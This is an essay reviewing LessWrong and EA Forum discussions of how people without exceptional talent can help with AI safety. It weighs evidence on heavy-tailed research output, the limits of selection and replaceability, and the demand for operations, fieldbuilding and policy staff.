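# What people who are not exceptional can do for AI safety

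## The question and who is asking it

AI safety is technical and governance work meant to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. Much of the public discussion takes place on two websites. LessWrong is a forum about human reasoning and AI where professional safety researchers post alongside amateurs. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA). According to Michael Nielsen (2022), the movement's founding idea is to use evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others most, and then to do it. Readers who start to worry about AI on either site soon come across 80,000 Hours, a career adviser with roots in EA. Stephen McAleese noted in *How can average people contribute to AI safety* (2025) that its guide to AI risk recommends two main paths, technical research and governance. In practice that means a research job at a company such as Anthropic, a doctorate at a leading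 university, a place at a policy think tank or an influential post in government.

Most readers will get none of these, and for more than a decade some of them have asked what else they could do. Much of the disagreement among the answers comes from people asking the question about very different people.

### How people have asked it

In late 2013, a LessWrong user asked an early version of this question, unrelated to AI, under the title *What should normal people do?* The user wanted to know how someone of roughly average or below-average intelligence, with utilitarian leanings and no exceptional talent, could best use their time and energy. The user suggested giving to charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends, learning the basic cognitive biases, and deferring to experts where they agree. Readers added wearing seat belts, investing in index funds, quitting smoking and checking rumours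 on Snopes before forwarding them. The reader with the longest list warned against winner-takes-all professions such as sport and music, and favoured the allied health professions for their job security. The advice is mostly sensible for living well, but very little of it concerns making the world better, which was half of what the user wanted.

In early 2017 Raemon, a community organiser, asked on the EA Forum what the average effective altruist should do about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. A popular view at the time was that the field needed clever people who could work out for themselves what to do, since nobody could tell them. Raemon partly agreed, but thought that few people could contribute that way and that the view left everyone else without a next step. He suggested giving 1% of income or more, doing grunt work for safety organisations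 (while taking care to be more of an asset than a burden), and taking on almost any project that builds deep skills and the habit of noticing what needs doing. He thought mainstream politics was close to useless for helping with alignment. When a reader proposed correcting misconceptions about AI in online debates, another replied that AI safety already had a reputation as the concern of outsiders who understood little about AI, so outreach by non-experts could do more harm than good. Raemon added that he regretted nearly every argument he had had about AI online.

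The question came up again on LessWrong in April 2022, when a user asked how people without the brains or technical skill for AI research could still help reduce the risk. The user noted that this describes most people, and mainly proposed looking after the researchers by cooking them healthy food, monitoring their health, slowing their ageing with drugs and keeping them company in bad periods. Another proposal was to mentor gifted children, since a mentor need not be a genius. These proposals are guesses, with no evidence that they would make AI research safer, and they assume that ordinary people can contribute only through exceptional ones. One commenter rejected that assumption, arguing that good policy and working conditions do more than geniuses. Another listed operations, movement-building, communication, web design and policy as areas where such people could help.

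That summer Olivia Addy asked a more personal version of the question on the EA Forum, titled "EA for dumb people?". She had been involved for nearly a year, had studied sociology at a mid-ranking university and had an average job, and she felt that the movement pitched itself to graduates of Oxford and Harvard. She feared that it was losing many others like her. Others had similar worries. Gaensbauer (2022), in *Who Want to Collaborate on an Effective Altruism for Dummies Sequence?*, mentioned several posts from the previous couple of months about EA becoming less welcoming to newcomers.

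The most upvoted reply to Addy came from Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy who posts as lukeprog. He wrote that he had dropped out of a counselling psychology degree, had spent his whole career among people he thought were mostly smarter than him, and skipped the many posts that required mathematics he didn't know. Another reader did not find this very comforting, because Muehlhauser had also written a report of more than a hundred pages on consciousness. One commenter replied more bluntly that intelligence matters for doing good, that the way the EA community is set up makes it matter more, and that less intelligent people should expect to achieve less than others there, though possibly still a great deal.

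One commenter tried to quantify the value of moderately able people. If each of seven stars multiplies a project's value by 100, it would take about 338 people who each multiply it by 1.1 to achieve as much (1.1ⁿ = 100⁷), and the commenter thought those 338 would be easier to find and employ than the seven stars. A sceptic pointed out that a steady 10% gets harder to add as a group grows, since Apple's 300th employee could hardly lift the share price as much as its fifth. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that contributions multiply. If they add up instead, 338 people who each add a tenth of the project's original value add about 34 times that value in total, while seven people who each add 99 times that value add 693 times.

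A year or two later, a forum user asked in *Mediocre EAs* how people who are not brilliant, and who now have ordinary jobs, families and little time, stay involved. One of the sixteen answers recommended dull tasks that nobody gets round to, such as fact-checking popular forum posts or testing new projects and sending useful feedback. Another compared effective altruism to bouldering, a hobby people can enjoy with friends without ever turning professional. A software tester who called herself mediocre reported ten years of normal jobs and steady donations, but other readers disputed the label because she had also helped get the Dutch EA community going. The answer closest to AI safety came from someone with unremarkable school and university results who was emailing politicians about catastrophic risks from AI and getting meetings with them.

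McAleese wrote his post after reading a scenario by Marius Hobbhahn, set in the late 2020s, in which nearly everyone is aware of AI but powerless over it. He found the scenario too pessimistic. He also thought rapid AI progress might bring many new readers to LessWrong, and wanted to have something ready for them.

### Three meanings of "non-exceptional"

The 2013 thread was about the median member of the public. Forum readers tend to misjudge who that is. A commenter on Addy's question cited a US Department of Education figure that 54% of American adults read below a sixth-grade level (age eleven or twelve). Someone who reads at that level is unlikely to be reading a long post about AI alignment. One reply in the 2013 thread made a similar objection, that somebody who reads about rationality and leans towards utilitarianism is already unusual.

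McAleese instead uses "average" to mean the median LessWrong reader. He divides people into those with great leverage over AI, such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei; those who worry about it but have little influence; and the general population, with little awareness and little influence. He addresses only the second group. It is hard to say exactly how much the median LessWrong reader differs from the public. Commenters on *What should normal people do?* quoted figures from the site's 2012 survey, in which the mean self-reported IQ was 138. That is almost certainly too high, since people with high scores are more likely to report them. An online test attached to the survey gave about 125, which would still put the typical respondent near the 95th percentile of the population.

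Some of the people asking are capable applicants whom selective programmes have turned down. Joseph Chu is a former machine learning scientist who has reproduced and extended published research on detecting truth and falsehood inside language models. 80,000 Hours declined to advise him, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work of this kind, rejected his project. He did not blame either of them, but he came away feeling that he was not competent enough to be useful. In 2019, Koehler's *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours’ research that might help with job-search frustrations* was already responding to people who could not get jobs at EA organisations and felt that the community undervalued everything else. An 80,000 Hours adviser later told readers of *Mediocre EAs* that a refusal reflects the organisation's limited capacity and does not mean that the person lacks potential, which is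 probably true but hard to feel after being turned down.

People switch between these meanings without noticing, and a reply to Addy offers a good explanation. Rich societies sort people by education and ability, so most of us know few people very unlike ourselves. When asked how we compare with everyone, we compare ourselves with our friends and colleagues. Addy called herself average, but she had a degree, and the same commenter said only about 38% of Americans over 25 have one. In *Help with an ordinary career*, a mathematics graduate with middling grades asks for advice for "someone mediocre like myself". Both may well be below the median of the EA Forum, but it isn't obvious that either is below the median of any other group.

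The confusion matters because good advice for one group can be bad for another. The person who asked in 2013, who taught pupils of varying ability, reported that telling the brightest to question expert opinion helped them understand why the experts held it, but telling weaker pupils the same pushed them towards conspiracy theories. In AI safety, "Keep applying and build up your skills" is reasonable advice for Chu, who may be one good project away from a job. For someone with no technical background and no wish to acquire one, it could mean years of rejections. The bouldering answer relieves a tired parent of a burden, but it might persuade a trained machine learning engineer to give up too early.

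### Counterfactual impact and comparative advantage

Two ideas help in telling which advice fits whom. One is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. *EA lessons from my father* describes how the writer's father took a job running a failing clinic for a non-profit healthcare system that was short of administrators willing to do such work. He had no reason to think he was better than average at it. But if an average administrator was enough to save the clinic, and nobody else would have taken the job, then the clinic stayed open because he took it. Even so, his impact was less than the clinic's whole value. If it had closed, other providers would have taken on some of its staff, equipment and patients, so his impact was only the waste he prevented. A much more talented person can have zero or even negative impact by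 winning a sought-after job over a candidate who would have done it as well or better.

A person's comparative advantage is the work they do best relative to others, even if others are better at everything. Suppose that Anna can cook dinner in 30 minutes and clean the kitchen in 30, while Ben needs 90 minutes to cook and 40 to clean. The two jobs take 120 minutes of work in total if Anna cleans and Ben cooks, but only 70 if she cooks and he cleans. Ben should clean, even though he is slower at it, because the household gives up much less cooking when he spends an hour cleaning than when Anna does.

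A person's comparative advantage depends on who else is around. One of Addy's respondents had been among the more analytical people in most of their friendship groups, but found after joining the EA community that their advantage there was in communication, management and dealing with people. Raemon saw a risk in this, because many people who were, like him, "pretty smart but not extremely smart" defaulted to community-building, and he distrusted any scheme that sent everyone without an obvious speciality to organise other people.

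### McAleese's suggestions

McAleese suggests seven things his readers can do, and gives a small first step for nearly all of them. They can learn the basic arguments before airing opinions about them; talk about AI risk with friends or online; join LessWrong or the more technical AI Alignment Forum, and comment or write posts there; try accessible technical work, such as evaluations (tests of what AI models can do) or reviews of existing research; donate; join protests; and avoid doing harm. For the reviews, he recommends AI research tools such as OpenAI's Deep Research, but these make the job easier for everyone, which lowers the counterfactual value of one more review.

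The suggestion to comment met the strongest resistance. A LessWrong reader objected that it was not good general advice because the site did not need a mass of comments from new users, though comments made for a specific reason were welcome. McAleese replied that comments give authors feedback and help readers clarify their own thinking, that many Alignment Forum posts receive none, and that voting filters out poor comments. Voting probably does protect the site, but it does less for newcomers. *Mediocre EAs* had observed that insufficiently researched or polished posts by unknown users usually get early downvotes and disappear, which makes writing them mostly useless. Chu kept a draft about AI risk to himself for a long time because he doubted it would be well received on LessWrong. Commenting looks weak as a regular task for beginners, though someone with a particular correction or relevant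 experience should post it.

Talking to people one already knows, by contrast, takes up no researcher's attention. *What we can do to prevent extinction by AI* makes it the default: "When in doubt, talk to people." Raemon regrets arguing with strangers on the internet, which is a reason to avoid some ways of doing this, but hardly a reason to avoid talking with a friend.

Another reader doubted that the list passed its own last test, because building evaluations, or funding work that happens to speed up the race between AI companies, might do harm. McAleese answered that avoiding every action that risks harm would mean doing nothing and leaving decisions to people who worry less. They agreed on most points, but the reader still saw no convincing account of how evaluations would reduce the danger. McAleese grants that the best contributors in a field like this one achieve far more than the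 average, but he bases his case on the claim that the average contribution can still be large in absolute terms.

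## Whether a few people do most of the good

McAleese's concession, that the best contributors achieve far more than the average, is also where the case against ordinary people doing safety research begins. The whole case runs like this:

1. Research output is heavy-tailed, meaning that a small share of researchers produces a large share of the value.
2. Selectors can tell in advance who those researchers will be.
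3. Mentors and jobs are scarce, so they should go to those few.
4. Everyone else should do something other than research.

People seldom state this whole view, but parts of it are common. One reader of Addy's post described a consensus among well-connected effective altruists that everyone outside the top 0.1% to 10% is "a rounding error". Kairos (2026), which trains people entering AI safety, assumes heavy-tailed returns to talent when it evaluates its programmes.

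### How unequal output is

Much of the evidence comes from *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), a literature review by Max Daniel, of the funder Coefficient Giving, and Benjamin Todd, of 80,000 Hours. They gathered data on scientists, founders, authors and ordinary workers, and found that the share of the total that comes from the people at the top varies enormously.

| What the data count | Share of top 10% | Share of top 1% |
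|---|---|---|
| Founders' equity in startups backed by Y Combinator | not given | over 80% |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction list, among authors with at least six | 68% | 46% |
| World income, 2005 | 60% | 21% |
| Citations over a whole career, among established physicists | 34% | 7.2% |
| Papers over a whole career, same physicists | 24% | 4.0% |
| Output of cooks and similar workers (corrected) | 16% | 1.8% |

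The review's figures in the last row, 31% and 3.7%, need correcting because they look twice as high as they should be. Daniel and Todd put the best cook in 10,000 at only 2.2 times the median, so the top 1% can hardly produce more than about 2% of the total. Their figure for the spread among such workers implies 1.8%. They warned readers that they had not checked their spreadsheets thoroughly. The error matters a little because they used the closeness of 3.7% and 4.0% to argue that thin-tailed and heavy-tailed work can look much alike in practice.

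The same data can sound more or less unequal depending on how it is described. Todd's shorter summary for 80,000 Hours, *How much do people differ in productivity?*, repeats the common claim that the top 10% of scientists get five times more citations than the other 90%. This is roughly right per person, but the other 90% still get about two-thirds of all citations.

None of these data come from AI safety, and commenters on the review doubted that some of them measure ability at all. The top 1% of bestselling authors stay on the bestseller list more than 25 times as long as the median bestselling author. One commenter thought that these top authors and their marketing teams were probably just a little better than the rest, in a market where the winner takes most of the sales. Citations have the same problem, since researchers tend to cite the paper that everyone else cites. Another commenter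 doubted that a funder should pay vastly more for the most-cited scientist, because the next scientist's work is probably not much worse and the most-cited scientist may end up using it anyway.

Daniel replied that altruists care about effects on the world, whether they come from talent, luck or anything else. That is true, but in a winner-takes-most market the winner's counterfactual impact is much smaller than their share of the total. If the leading textbook had never appeared, students would have learned nearly as much from its closest rival. One commenter contrasted textbooks with landscaping, where a local firm can do well without the world's best landscaper. AI safety probably includes both kinds of work. A training method that every AI company can copy is more like the textbook, while running routine tests on each new model is more like landscaping.

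### A worked example

Suppose a person's output is e^(σx), where x is their ability, measured on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets how much ability affects output. Output is then log-normal, a distribution that tends to arise when many independent factors multiply. One extra standard deviation of ability multiplies output by 1.1 if σ = 0.1, 2.7 if σ = 1 and 7.4 if σ = 2.

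We can find the share that comes from the top fraction p by weighting each person by their output. This moves the bell curve right by σ without changing its shape. If a fraction p of people have ability above z, they produce Φ(σ − z) of the total, where Φ(y) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of y. For the top 1%, z is 2.33, so at σ = 1 their share is Φ(−1.33), or about 9%.

| Spread σ | Share of top 1% | Share of bottom 90% | Median person's output, relative to the average |
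|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 9% | 61% | 61% |
| 2 | 37% | 24% | 14% |

All three rows are heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense, but a log-normal distribution with a small enough spread is practically the same as a normal one. A commenter with a background in finance made this point against the review, complaining that people hear "log-normal" and conclude that the top 1% must matter a great deal. The commenter also simulated the product of two traits that each vary as much as IQ, and the top 1% produced only 1.6% of the total. Daniel and Todd advise against treating "heavy-tailed" as a yes-or-no property, though parts of their review read as if it were one. The claim that research is heavy-tailed is informative only with a figure for the spread. The physicists' career citations correspond to a σ of about 0.87, while the Y Combinator figure would need a σ above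 3.

McAleese replies that even an average contribution can be large in absolute terms, since AI safety is important and neglected. In the last column, the median researcher produces 61% of the average at σ = 1, so if the average researcher does a lot of good, the median one does too. At σ = 2 the median falls to 14%, which could still be a lot if the field as a whole achieves enough. But McAleese doesn't estimate how much the field achieves, and the importance of a problem does not show that the people working on it are making progress. His reply shows that contributing much less than the best researchers doesn't mean contributing nothing, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary researcher contributes.

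### Picking out the best in advance

The table shows ex-post performance, which is what people actually produced. Someone choosing a career or a trainee needs to know ex-ante performance, which is what one could have predicted beforehand. The two can differ greatly. If everyone in a lottery buys one ticket, a few people win nearly all the money, even though everyone had the same expected winnings before the draw.

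Daniel and Todd show that this can happen even when a good predictor exists. Suppose output is intelligence multiplied by luck, the two are independent, and only intelligence can be measured. A person's predicted output is then their intelligence multiplied by average luck. If intelligence follows a bell curve, so do the predictions, however extreme the luck. 80,000 Hours notes that a heavy tail that comes from luck is not very important in practice, because nobody can act on it.

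The best evidence that performance can be predicted comes from science. Daniel and Todd rely mainly on a 2016 study by Sinatra and colleagues, who modelled the citations to each paper as the author's constant ability multiplied by the luck of that paper. The main sample was 2,887 physicists with long publishing careers. Luck explained most of the variation between single papers, but it averaged out over a career, and ability became the main reason some physicists collected far more citations than others. Scores from much younger people also help predict citations. Among contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, each extra point, out of 42, goes with 4.5% more citations later, so a ten-point lead goes with about 55% more.

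These results are less useful for choosing trainees than they look. The study included only physicists who had published regularly for two decades, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. Estimating ability from someone's first six years of papers takes sixteen years, because the model counts citations ten years after publication. A newcomer applying for a mentor may have no papers, and even forecasts of a standard citation score based on a physicist's first 20 papers were off by more than two standard deviations for about 40% of those with long publication lists.

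Selectors therefore fall back on tests and interviews. In the studies that Daniel and Todd reviewed, the correlation between tests of general mental ability and job performance ranges from 0.22 to 0.65. Later work favours the lower figures. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain that earlier researchers had over-corrected for people already in a job differing less from one another than applicants do. They put the correlation at 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.33 for work samples and 0.31 for tests of mental ability, which newer data lowered to 0.23. Combining several methods raises the average correlation to about 0.47. These figures come from hiring in general, so they are only a rough guide to selecting researchers.

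Suppose scores in a selection process correlate 0.5 with ability, which is a little generous. Predicted output in the worked example is then still log-normal, but with half the spread. At σ = 1, the top 1% of scorers produce 3.4% of the total, compared with 9% for the people who turn out to be the most productive 1%. The lowest-scoring 90% produce 78% of the total at σ = 1, and still produce 61% at σ = 2. Selection is still worthwhile, since a top scorer produces several times the average. But a field that admitted only the top 1% of scorers would lose most of its potential output, unless it had no room for the others anyway.

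It may be easier to rule people out than to rank those who remain. A Canadian programme rated inventions for a fee, and many inventors went ahead whatever rating they received. Of the highest-rated inventions, 55% succeeded commercially, compared with none of the lowest-rated. But a commenter who looked at the results thought the programme could barely distinguish between inventions in the broad group just below the top. Daniel and Todd still guess that predictable, heavy-tailed differences are common in complex work such as research and leadership. They call this debatable, and say the review made them slightly less confident of it.

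### Replaceability

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships in which newcomers do research under a mentor accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Some people conclude that they needn't apply, because with so many candidates someone else would do the job just as well. This is a claim about replaceability, or how well the next-best candidate could have done the same work.

80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) tested the idea by simulating random applicants in a spreadsheet. When productivity followed a bell curve, the gap between the best two applicants shrank as more people applied, levelling out at around 0.3 standard deviations. When productivity was log-normal with a wide spread, the gap grew. A larger pool contains more people who might come close to the best applicant, but it is also more likely to contain someone far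 ahead of everyone else, and this second effect is stronger when the spread is wide. The two effects cancel when the log-normal distribution's σ is about 0.4, and above that a larger pool makes the best applicant harder to replace.

Among 100 applicants, the best is on average about 0.36 standard deviations above the second in ability. If σ = 0.1, the best produces about 4% more than the second, and losing them hardly matters. If σ = 1, the best produces about 43% more, and an employer would have good reason to mind losing them.

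But employers have to judge ability from test results and interviews, and the applicant who comes first has usually been lucky as well as able. If the selection process correlates 0.5 with ability, a lead of 0.36 in the scores implies an expected lead of only 0.18 in ability. That means about 2% more output at σ = 0.1 and 20% at σ = 1. The gaps shrank in the same way when 80,000 Hours modelled errors of judgement in its own spreadsheet.

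The gap between the last person hired and the next applicant is much smaller when an organisation takes many people at once. One employer told 80,000 Hours that it had plenty of similarly good candidates, but it was hiring ten people. In the log-normal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is a twentieth of the gap between the first two. With 100 applicants, the tenth is about 0.06 standard deviations above the eleventh, which at σ = 1 means 6% more output, or 3% after allowing for the imperfect test. The cohort would therefore lose almost nothing if the eleventh applicant took the tenth's place. An applicant who just misses out also learns very little about their ability from the rejection.

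80,000 Hours lists several reasons to distrust the model. People who would be bad at a job seldom apply, and people who are overqualified look for something more senior, so real applicants may differ less than the model assumes. The chance of being the best applicant also falls quickly as the pool grows. Someone two standard deviations above average has only about a 10% chance of being the best of 100 applicants. 80,000 Hours still encourages people to apply for jobs they don't expect to get, because applying takes little effort compared with doing the job, many people underrate themselves, and the outcome is partly random. Even a fully replaceable person may do some good by accepting, because the runner-up is then free to do something else useful.

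### What everyone else should do

Even if a few researchers produce most of the value and selectors can find them, the rest shouldn't necessarily leave research. A hiring committee compares people for one post, while each applicant has to compare all the jobs they could do. The committee may be right to reject someone who would have been 20% less productive than the winner. Another research job could still be that person's best option, or they might do much more good elsewhere. The reader who worked out that 338 modest contributors could match seven stars similarly argued that the usual view of heavy tails suits a committee filling one role but may fail when there are many possible roles.

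The argument also holds only if other work is less demanding than research. Daniel and Todd expect wide differences in organisational leadership too, so a rule that only stars should do heavy-tailed work would keep ordinary people out of some of the jobs they might turn to instead. A better rule is for people to look for the work that suits them best. 80,000 Hours suggests that rising from the 80th percentile of a heavy-tailed field to the 90th or 95th could multiply a person's output several times. In the worked example, those moves multiply output by 1.6 and 2.2 respectively at σ = 1, and by 2.4 and 5 at σ = 2. Such gains could justify leaving research for work one is better at, or equally, leaving other work for research.

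In *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution* (2024), Sarah Weiler went further and questioned whether impact belongs to individuals. Her example is the polio vaccine, which saved lives only because governments distributed it, health workers injected it and parents agreed to it. Its inventors also owed much to the people who taught and supported them. If all these people share the credit, she argued, nobody's share is likely to be orders of magnitude larger than everyone else's. She also feared that talk of a vital few makes those few arrogant and leaves others feeling powerless.

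Jeff Kaufman answered with a case in which two people have jobs that do neither good nor harm, but one gives $100,000 a year to effective charities and the other gives $1,000. Weiler agreed that, other things being equal, the larger donor has 100 times the impact. Within two weeks she had softened her conclusions, tentatively accepting that counterfactual impact follows a power law in some situations. I think Kaufman's case shows why dividing up the credit is not enough to decide what to do.

 

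A researcher's teachers deserve some of the credit for her work, but they have already done their part, whichever job she now takes. She needs to know what her own choice would change. This reply does not answer Weiler's worry about discouragement. In the discussion of Weiler's *Critique*, a commenter who believed that impact is heavy-tailed nevertheless described how people talk themselves out of contributing. They reason that the top people have the most impact and that they may not be among them, then conclude that they will have no impact and might as well give up. The commenter replied that a decent chance of being among the best can be worth pursuing, and that people who fall short can still have more than a negligible impact.

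The sceptics have a good case about original research. A LessWrong moderator, explaining how to judge newcomers' posts about AI, wrote that new intellectual contributions take a considerable combination of intelligence and dedication, and that "not everyone is cut out" for them. The moderator added that people who move into governance or community-building because it feels easier still need to understand the field. The moderator's test for newcomers relies more on effort than on talent. They read for about 16 hours, spend four more making progress on one small question, and write up the result. Those twenty hours won't prove that someone can do research, but they would learn more from them than from comparing themselves with famous researchers.

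In a separate discussion, a commenter defended blunt advice by comparing alignment research with medicine, which turns away weak students at every stage. The commenter argued that because alignment research has few such filters and bad work can do harm, people should partly filter themselves. Another participant replied that newcomers to AI safety hear "you might not be smart enough" far more often than people in other selective fields, and that too many give up early as a result. Both can be right, since the people who heed such warnings are not necessarily the ones who should.

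In *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, Trevor Levin (posting as tlevin, 2022) estimated that only 100 to 200 people did such research full time. He argued that because careers differ so much in impact, people should start with the most valuable one they might be good at and rule it out only on good evidence. For most, that meant trying technical research for a few months, though he advised people to skip it if they had studied a reasonable amount for the SAT, the American college entrance test, and still scored below 700 in mathematics. He thought the main objection to his argument was that the field needs a handful of "super-geniuses" and that "mere geniuses" would get in the way. In response, he cited researchers at Redwood Research and Anthropic, who seemed to think that less extraordinary people could help with engineering, interpretability and data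 labelling.

In May 2023 Levin withdrew the conclusion and said that most people early in their careers should try to contribute to AI governance, unless they had exceptional talent for alignment research or were a very strong fit for something else. His stated reason was that governance now seemed more tractable than he had thought and alignment research less so, not that ordinary researchers were useless. He still stood by much of his reasoning, including the advice to start with the most important work. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026) estimates that the number of researchers has since grown to a few thousand, and reports that each new one adds less, especially outside the top 10% of research talent.

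## Jobs in AI safety outside research

Someone who is unlikely to become a leading researcher may do more good by supporting researchers or applying their results. AI safety organisations need people to hire staff, run programmes, manage money and explain research to governments and the public. Kairos and Constellation, which train people for the field, estimated in April 2026 that only a few hundred people did this kind of work. They think it is harder to find good people for these jobs than for research. That helps an ordinary applicant only if they can do the jobs, and many are demanding.

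### What the jobs involve

Operations staff handle an organisation's administration, including contracts, the shared mailbox and payroll. As the organisation grows, they also run hiring and choose the systems a larger team will need. Fieldbuilders bring people and money into AI safety by running fellowships, matching candidates with employers or advising donors. The two kinds of work overlap, and people in the field call anyone who does either a generalist.

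Kairos and Constellation divide operations into hard ops, such as finance, legal work and human resources, and soft ops, such as programme management and talent management. An accountant can keep an organisation's books without an opinion about AI, so employers can usually hire experienced professionals for hard ops from outside the field. Someone who runs a fellowship has to judge which mentors to invite and which applicants look promising, and doing that well requires knowing what the field is trying to achieve. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the fieldbuilder Weronika Zurek argues that much of this knowledge is tacit and that reading groups don't teach it, so employers often have to hire from inside the community. Almost every operations job in a small organisation requires some familiarity with AI safety, while a large organisation can employ a finance specialist who has none.

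Research managers support researchers and their mentors and keep projects moving. Zurek reports that they are particularly hard to find and that a good one does not have to be a great researcher. A public affairs worker wrote on the EA Forum that communications staff need to understand research well enough to explain it, while grantmakers ideally can also predict whether a line of research will work.

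Policy work also requires knowing how government works. MATS, which runs a well-known research fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees had met many technically strong candidates who didn't know which government agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. People learn political timing and how to get things through a bureaucracy mostly from mentors and internships. The job is largely explaining technical matters to non-experts, working with people who disagree, and accepting partial wins. Zurek points out that policy staff often have to live in Washington or Brussels, and that some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy.

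The pay can be good. In 2026 Kairos advertised generalist jobs at $105,000 to $145,000, or up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its senior jobs paid $140,000 to $195,000, or up to $270,000 in the Bay Area. Kairos is well funded, and smaller organisations may well pay less.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety needs more than engineers* (2026) encourages people without technical skills to apply for AI safety jobs. One of its writers, Avital, once assumed that the field needed only technical talent and money, and went to graduate school for medieval history instead. The article suggests that readers look for their strengths in what others ask their advice about, or in what most people seem strangely bad at. Good writers might then consider communications, and good managers of teams or events might try operations or fieldbuilding. People who can navigate bureaucracy and work with those very unlike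 themselves may suit governance or electoral politics. The article also advises applicants to learn about current developments in AI and their risks, then make their skills visible through a better CV, a personal website, testimonials or published writing. Its advice about fit is sensible, but it does not discuss how competitive the jobs are.

### Evidence of a shortage

Kairos and Constellation expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while about seven programmes for other kinds of work would train around 300. According to the notes to *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, the LessWrong version of their post, the research figure includes part-time programmes and is partly extrapolated from data up to late 2024. The contrast is also less telling than it looks, because each group has roughly as many trainees as its size would suggest. Research fellows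 outnumber other trainees by about seven or eight to one, and researchers already outnumber other staff by something like ten to one.

The 300 people in training include journalists, entrepreneurs, policy staff in America and Europe, and organisers of university groups, most of whom still want to become researchers. Kairos and Constellation estimate that the existing routes into fieldbuilding lead to only five to ten hires a year.

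Kairos and Constellation's most direct evidence comes from hiring. They report that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies draw hundreds of applications but often only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements. This evidence is anecdotal, the employers are anonymous, and the two organisations published it while announcing a programme to train generalists. The result also depends on the definition of "qualified", which required applicants to be strongly committed to the mission, know AI safety reasonably well and be generally competent. An excellent hospital administrator who knew little about AI safety would not qualify. The figure therefore shows that few applicants have all three qualities, but not how many could acquire the one they lack.

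Some employers report otherwise. In 2026, a small team trying to enter the field as generalists interviewed hiring managers and job-seekers. One organisation had received 670 applications for one special projects job. Another manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready for the next stage. Employers' accounts may differ partly because managers learn more about candidates later in the process. One organisation found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. In an earlier round of interviews, the leader of a small research organisation said that operations hiring was not among its main problems, because it had recently filled the job through a referral.

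Zurek gathered roughly three years of published writing about hiring and also concluded that generalists are scarce, especially heads of operations and chiefs of staff. Employers can find people who are experienced or committed to the mission, but rarely both. An unfilled senior post can hold back a whole organisation, because a good head of operations may allow it to hire several more researchers.

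This is only partly independent support, because the review draws heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot. Zurek, who had been around AI safety for four months, reports finding almost no public information about hiring at policy organisations, no solid evidence that founders are scarce and no reliable recent count of the people working in the field. Nobody can say how severe the shortage is without knowing how many jobs there are.

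Readers also questioned her claim that there are close to no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside AI safety. She told one that such people exist but that employers have no obvious place to find them. Another reader was not persuaded and suspected that employers were looking in the wrong places. This reader pointed out that the environmental, labour and religious movements have employed organisers for decades, and that the Sierra Club has chapters in every American state. This is a good objection as far as organising skill goes, but a Sierra Club organiser would still have to learn about AI safety.

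### Whether to hire researchers or managers

A 2025 EA Forum post suggested that the shortage comes from a lack of fellowship places for non-researchers. The writer had completed a selective pre-university fellowship, then spent six months applying unsuccessfully to other programmes. In about 30 hours of research into the field's talent pipeline, the writer found more than 20 full-time fellowships, but only three were for non-researchers, and each accepted at most 2% of applicants. Yet in a survey, 25 EA leaders rated leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit for.

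The post argued that research fellowships filter out the wrong people. They select for research ability, but fellows also learn about the field and meet employers, which helps them get jobs in advocacy or management. Someone at, say, the 94th percentile for research may be rejected, and nobody in the field may ever discover that the same person is at the 99th percentile for government work. The fellowships also make research look like the normal way into the field, so thousands apply to them while few people write to organisations to offer other skills.

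The post then compared two candidates for a senior job managing people. One had trained at MATS, become a researcher and risen to research manager. The other had an MBA and years of management experience at a technology company, and had discovered AI safety mid-career. The author thought many employers would wrongly doubt the second candidate's commitment, even if that person gave 10% of their income to charity or ran an AI safety group.

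An experienced hiring manager replied that they would choose the researcher, because they had trained researchers to manage people adequately but could not give the outside manager enough technical understanding to set priorities well. They added that managers at technology companies often have technical degrees too. Commitment was not the reason, since they set a low bar for it and had hired at least four people who looked less aligned with effective altruism than either candidate. Two or three of those four might not have got through if someone else had reviewed the applications. The hiring manager did think that a fellowship such as MATS helps its graduates in another way, because employers know what excellence there looks like.

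A former civil servant who teaches university mathematics agreed, arguing that organisations can teach leadership by gradually giving people more responsibility, but can't send a manager away to study mathematics for five years. The teacher once taught technical skills to non-technical staff at an EA organisation, and all of them dropped out.

Several employers and job-seekers in the 2026 interviews, however, thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. One organisation had hired someone with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions, and that person quickly made it much more efficient. Another had let researchers run its operations and then had to correct their work. A former head of AI Safety ANZ doubted that weeks would be enough without a lot of individual mentoring, and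 warned that an employee who never learned to understand strategy would be hard to promote.

The two sides mostly have different jobs in mind. Choosing between research projects takes technical judgement, and the hiring manager is probably right that it is easier to teach management to someone who already has that judgement. Running payroll or dealing with a ministry takes much less technical judgement. The mathematics lessons show how hard it is to turn managers into technical staff, but most operations jobs do not require that.

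### Why a shortage does not mean a low bar

AI safety is short of both qualified candidates and people who could train them. According to the MATS interviews, each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. Organisations therefore look for people who can work almost unsupervised, and they fear hiring mistakes. They trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague they know, more than credentials, interviews or even publications, which puts an able outsider with no contacts at a serious disadvantage.

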